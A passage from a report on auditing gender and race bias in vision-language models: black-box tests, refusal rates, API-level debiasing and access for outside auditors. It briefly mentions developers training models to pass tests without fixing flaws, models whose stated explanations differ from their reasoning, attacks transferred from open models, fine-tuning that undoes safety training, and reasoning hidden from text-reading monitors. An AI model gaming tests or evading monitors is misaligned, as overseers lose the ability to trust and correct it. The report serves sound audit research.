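A well-chosen input can still rule out some explanations. A researcher could replace the picture with the words "a man in scrubs" or "a woman in scrubs". If the model still favors the man, its language side can produce the bias without an image. This doesn't rule out the vision encoder as another source, because the picture might add to the bias separately.

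Casper and colleagues point out that a black-box auditor of a closed product can't study its input and output filters separately from the model. Asking the model why it chose the man doesn't help much either, since they report that models' explanations tend not to match their actual reasoning.

### Measuring bias in closed models

Many bias tests fail on closed models because the models refuse to answer. Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, drew 300 prompts from each of four benchmarks that ask about a person in a picture. GPT-5 refused 49 to 97% of them, depending on the benchmark, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 81 to 100%. Open-weight models also refused often. Refusing to judge a stranger's character from a portrait is reasonable, but it doesn't show how the model treats people in tasks it accepts.

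Hirota and colleagues therefore presented a face photograph as the user's own ("I've attached my photo") and asked the models to write a story about an imaginary person, explain a college-level term, or answer exam questions, all unrelated to the photo. An unbiased model should give its characters the same mix of jobs whether the user looks male or female. The scores below use total variation distance, which measures how far apart distributions are, on a scale from 0 to 100.

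| Model | Stories, gender | Stories, race | Explanations, gender | Exams, gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.5 | 16.8 | 3.6 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 26.3 | 21.2 | 6.9 | 1.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.3 | 19.5 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21.6 | 17.7 | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| Median open-weight model | 36.3 | 23.8 | 3.2 | 1.7 |

None of the models refused. In the stories, characters were more often mechanics for male users and nurses for female users.

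Hirota and colleagues conclude that the closed models are less biased than the open-weight ones. The story scores support this, but all four closed models have a higher gender score on explanations than the median open-weight model. The exam scores are hard to compare because a model that answers nearly every question correctly can have only a small gap between groups.

Chance also raises these scores. With 500 stories per gender and 20 equally common jobs, two groups with the same underlying job frequencies would differ by about 11 points on average if the score compares them directly. Much of GPT-5's 14.5 may therefore be noise, and randomly splitting the stories written for men and comparing the two groups would show how much. The test also measures something different from who gets picked as the doctor, because a model may give the character the user's gender, which Hirota and colleagues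 allow, and then choose a stereotypical job for that character.

Chen and colleagues used their face-only edits to run a large counterfactual test on closed models. For each question, they compared 2,160 pairs of faces and asked about every pair twice, which took 4,320 queries per model. When asked who earns more, models often ranked Black women below almost every other group and favoured white men, a pattern that a test of gender alone would miss. All the pairs come from 48 photographs, however, so more queries about the same photographs would give more precise results but wouldn't show whether they hold in other settings.

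Results also depend on which inputs the auditor thinks to try. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the test can train a model to pass it without fixing the underlying flaw. Keeping some of the test's pictures and questions private makes this harder.

### Reducing bias without access to activations

The simplest fix is to add a fairness instruction to the prompt. The same instruction lowered salary bias in one LLaVA model and raised it in another, so its effect is hard to predict. Developers have to test it on the exact model they use and retest it after each update.

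A developer can also adapt the face swap that Weng and colleagues used in GLIP by sending the API both the original photograph and the face-swapped version, then averaging the answers. In the scrubs example, the logit differences of 2.0 and 0.5 average to 1.25, whichever photograph was the original. If the API returns only text, the developer can compare the two replies and pass the case to a person when they differ. The method doubles the API cost, depends on the quality of the edit, and would ruin answers to questions where gender is relevant.

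If the API returns embeddings, the user can correct bias more directly. Suppose the first coordinate encodes gender, and a search service represents "doctor" as (0.28, 0.96), a male doctor's picture as (0.6, 0.8) and a female doctor's as (−0.6, 0.8). The man's picture scores 0.94 and the woman's 0.60. Projecting gender out of the text vector leaves (0, 0.96), and both pictures then score 0.77. Only the query needs correcting, so the user can leave stored image vectors unchanged.

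Equal average scores don't guarantee equal shares of the top ten, because one group's scores may vary more. The user can't remove one attention head's contribution, since the API returns only the sum of all the heads' contributions. The correction also works only where the user does the comparison. A generative VLM behind an API computes its own visual tokens, and the user can't replace them.

Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model. A customer could train it on balanced examples to reduce a stereotype, but couldn't check whether the model still encodes the stereotype, as the text-only models that Bouchouchi and colleagues studied did. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can undo most of a model's safety training, so refusals are worth testing again afterwards.

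### Using an open-weight model as a stand-in

No published study appears to have tested whether a bias location or direction found in one VLM holds in another, so a researcher who traces a bias in LLaVA or Qwen would only be assuming that a closed model works the same way. Retraining results give some reason to doubt that assumption, since they pointed to the vision encoder in CLIP but the text side in PaliGemma2.

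Directions for other concepts do transfer between models, but researchers have needed access to the internals of both. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) describes the usual approach, which is to run the same inputs through models A and B and fit a map between their activations:

activation in B ≈ M × (activation in A) + b

A steering direction is the difference between two activations, so the constant b cancels, and the direction in B is M times the direction in A. In text-only models, *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) found that directions translated in a similar way scored 5.6 points lower on a measure of steering faithfulness than directions computed in the target model. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) maps directions from a small model to a larger one of the same family, and *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025)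 used transferred directions to reduce toxic text. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) applies the idea across language and vision models.

The method in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (2026) requires the least access to the target model. It rebuilds a direction in that model without labelled examples of the behaviour from it, but still needs the model's activations on a set of reference inputs. An ordinary API doesn't expose activations, so a researcher can't fit the map used to transfer the direction, and couldn't apply the direction even if someone else supplied it.

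Inputs developed on an open-weight model can also work on a closed one. According to Casper and colleagues, several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were prompts that researchers had optimised on open-weight models. A similar approach might work for bias. In an open-weight model, pink scrubs more than doubled the internal lean towards "female" for nurses, so an auditor could test whether they also change a closed model's answers. A positive result would show that the closed model responds to the colour, but not which component responds.

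### Access for outside auditors

Casper and colleagues argue that serious audits need white-box access, as well as "outside-the-box" access to training data, documentation and internal test results. Queries can reveal that a model treats people unequally, but no finite number of them can rule it out. They give an example of stronger evidence about sycophancy, the tendency to echo a user's opinions. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user is conservative or liberal, the model would be unlikely to adapt its answers to the user's politics.

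That kind of evidence will rarely be available for gender, because the VLMs that researchers have examined encode gender clearly. An auditor would have to change the gender signal and show that the answers stay the same. Outside-the-box access may be more useful here, since the auditor could check the training photographs to see, for example, how many of the surgeons are men.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum an informative audit needs. Black-box audits work for any model design, carry fewer risks, and measure how the system behaves in practice. A hiring tool's answers are the most direct evidence of whether it treats applicants unequally. Deeper access is more useful for finding the cause of unequal treatment and for checking whether a repair removed that cause or only improved the test score.

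Developers' main objection is security. A leak could expose trade secrets to competitors and, if it included the weights, help people misuse the model. Access to training photographs or user conversations would also raise privacy concerns. Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, a claim that Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated.

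Several arrangements could give auditors deeper access without handing over the weights:

- **A research API** lets auditors run white-box methods remotely. The developer has to watch what it returns, because some combinations of weights and activations could allow someone to reconstruct the model.
- **A mock model** lets auditors write and debug their code before the developer runs it on the real one. For a patching study, the developer could return just one effect size per attention head.
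- **On-site access** lets auditors work in a secure room at the developer's offices. Casper and colleagues compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs over 300 inspectors for nuclear sites.
- **Clean teams**, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines them, are people who see confidential information but are kept apart from their organisation's competitive decisions.

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) discusses sandboxes and encrypted APIs. Contracts can add confidentiality terms and rules against conflicts of interest, as they do in financial auditing.

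A law that requires an audit doesn't necessarily let the auditor see a model's activations. When Casper and colleagues reviewed the law in early 2024, New York City already required bias audits of automated hiring tools, and the draft EU AI Act provided for some external oversight. But they found that calls for audits often didn't specify the level of access, and that developers had strong incentives to limit access unless the law required more. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* still described black-box access as typical of third-party evaluations.

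A model's developer can still examine its activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic needs interpretability to catch unwanted behaviour in training and deployment and to investigate incidents. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so monitors that read only text may miss more. Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations.

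*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic tool that could be relevant to bias. The researchers trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. They used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, mainly to look for safety problems. The descriptions sometimes mention a user's gender or occupation when the context implies it. In a bias audit, this would show that the model had inferred the user's gender, but not that its answer depended on it. The researchers released code and trained versions for open models, so others can try the method on those models.

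In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, Anthropic says it will also embed outside evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. They are to verify safety practices, report incidents and track measures such as how much AI research is done by AI. The plan doesn't list social bias among their tasks.
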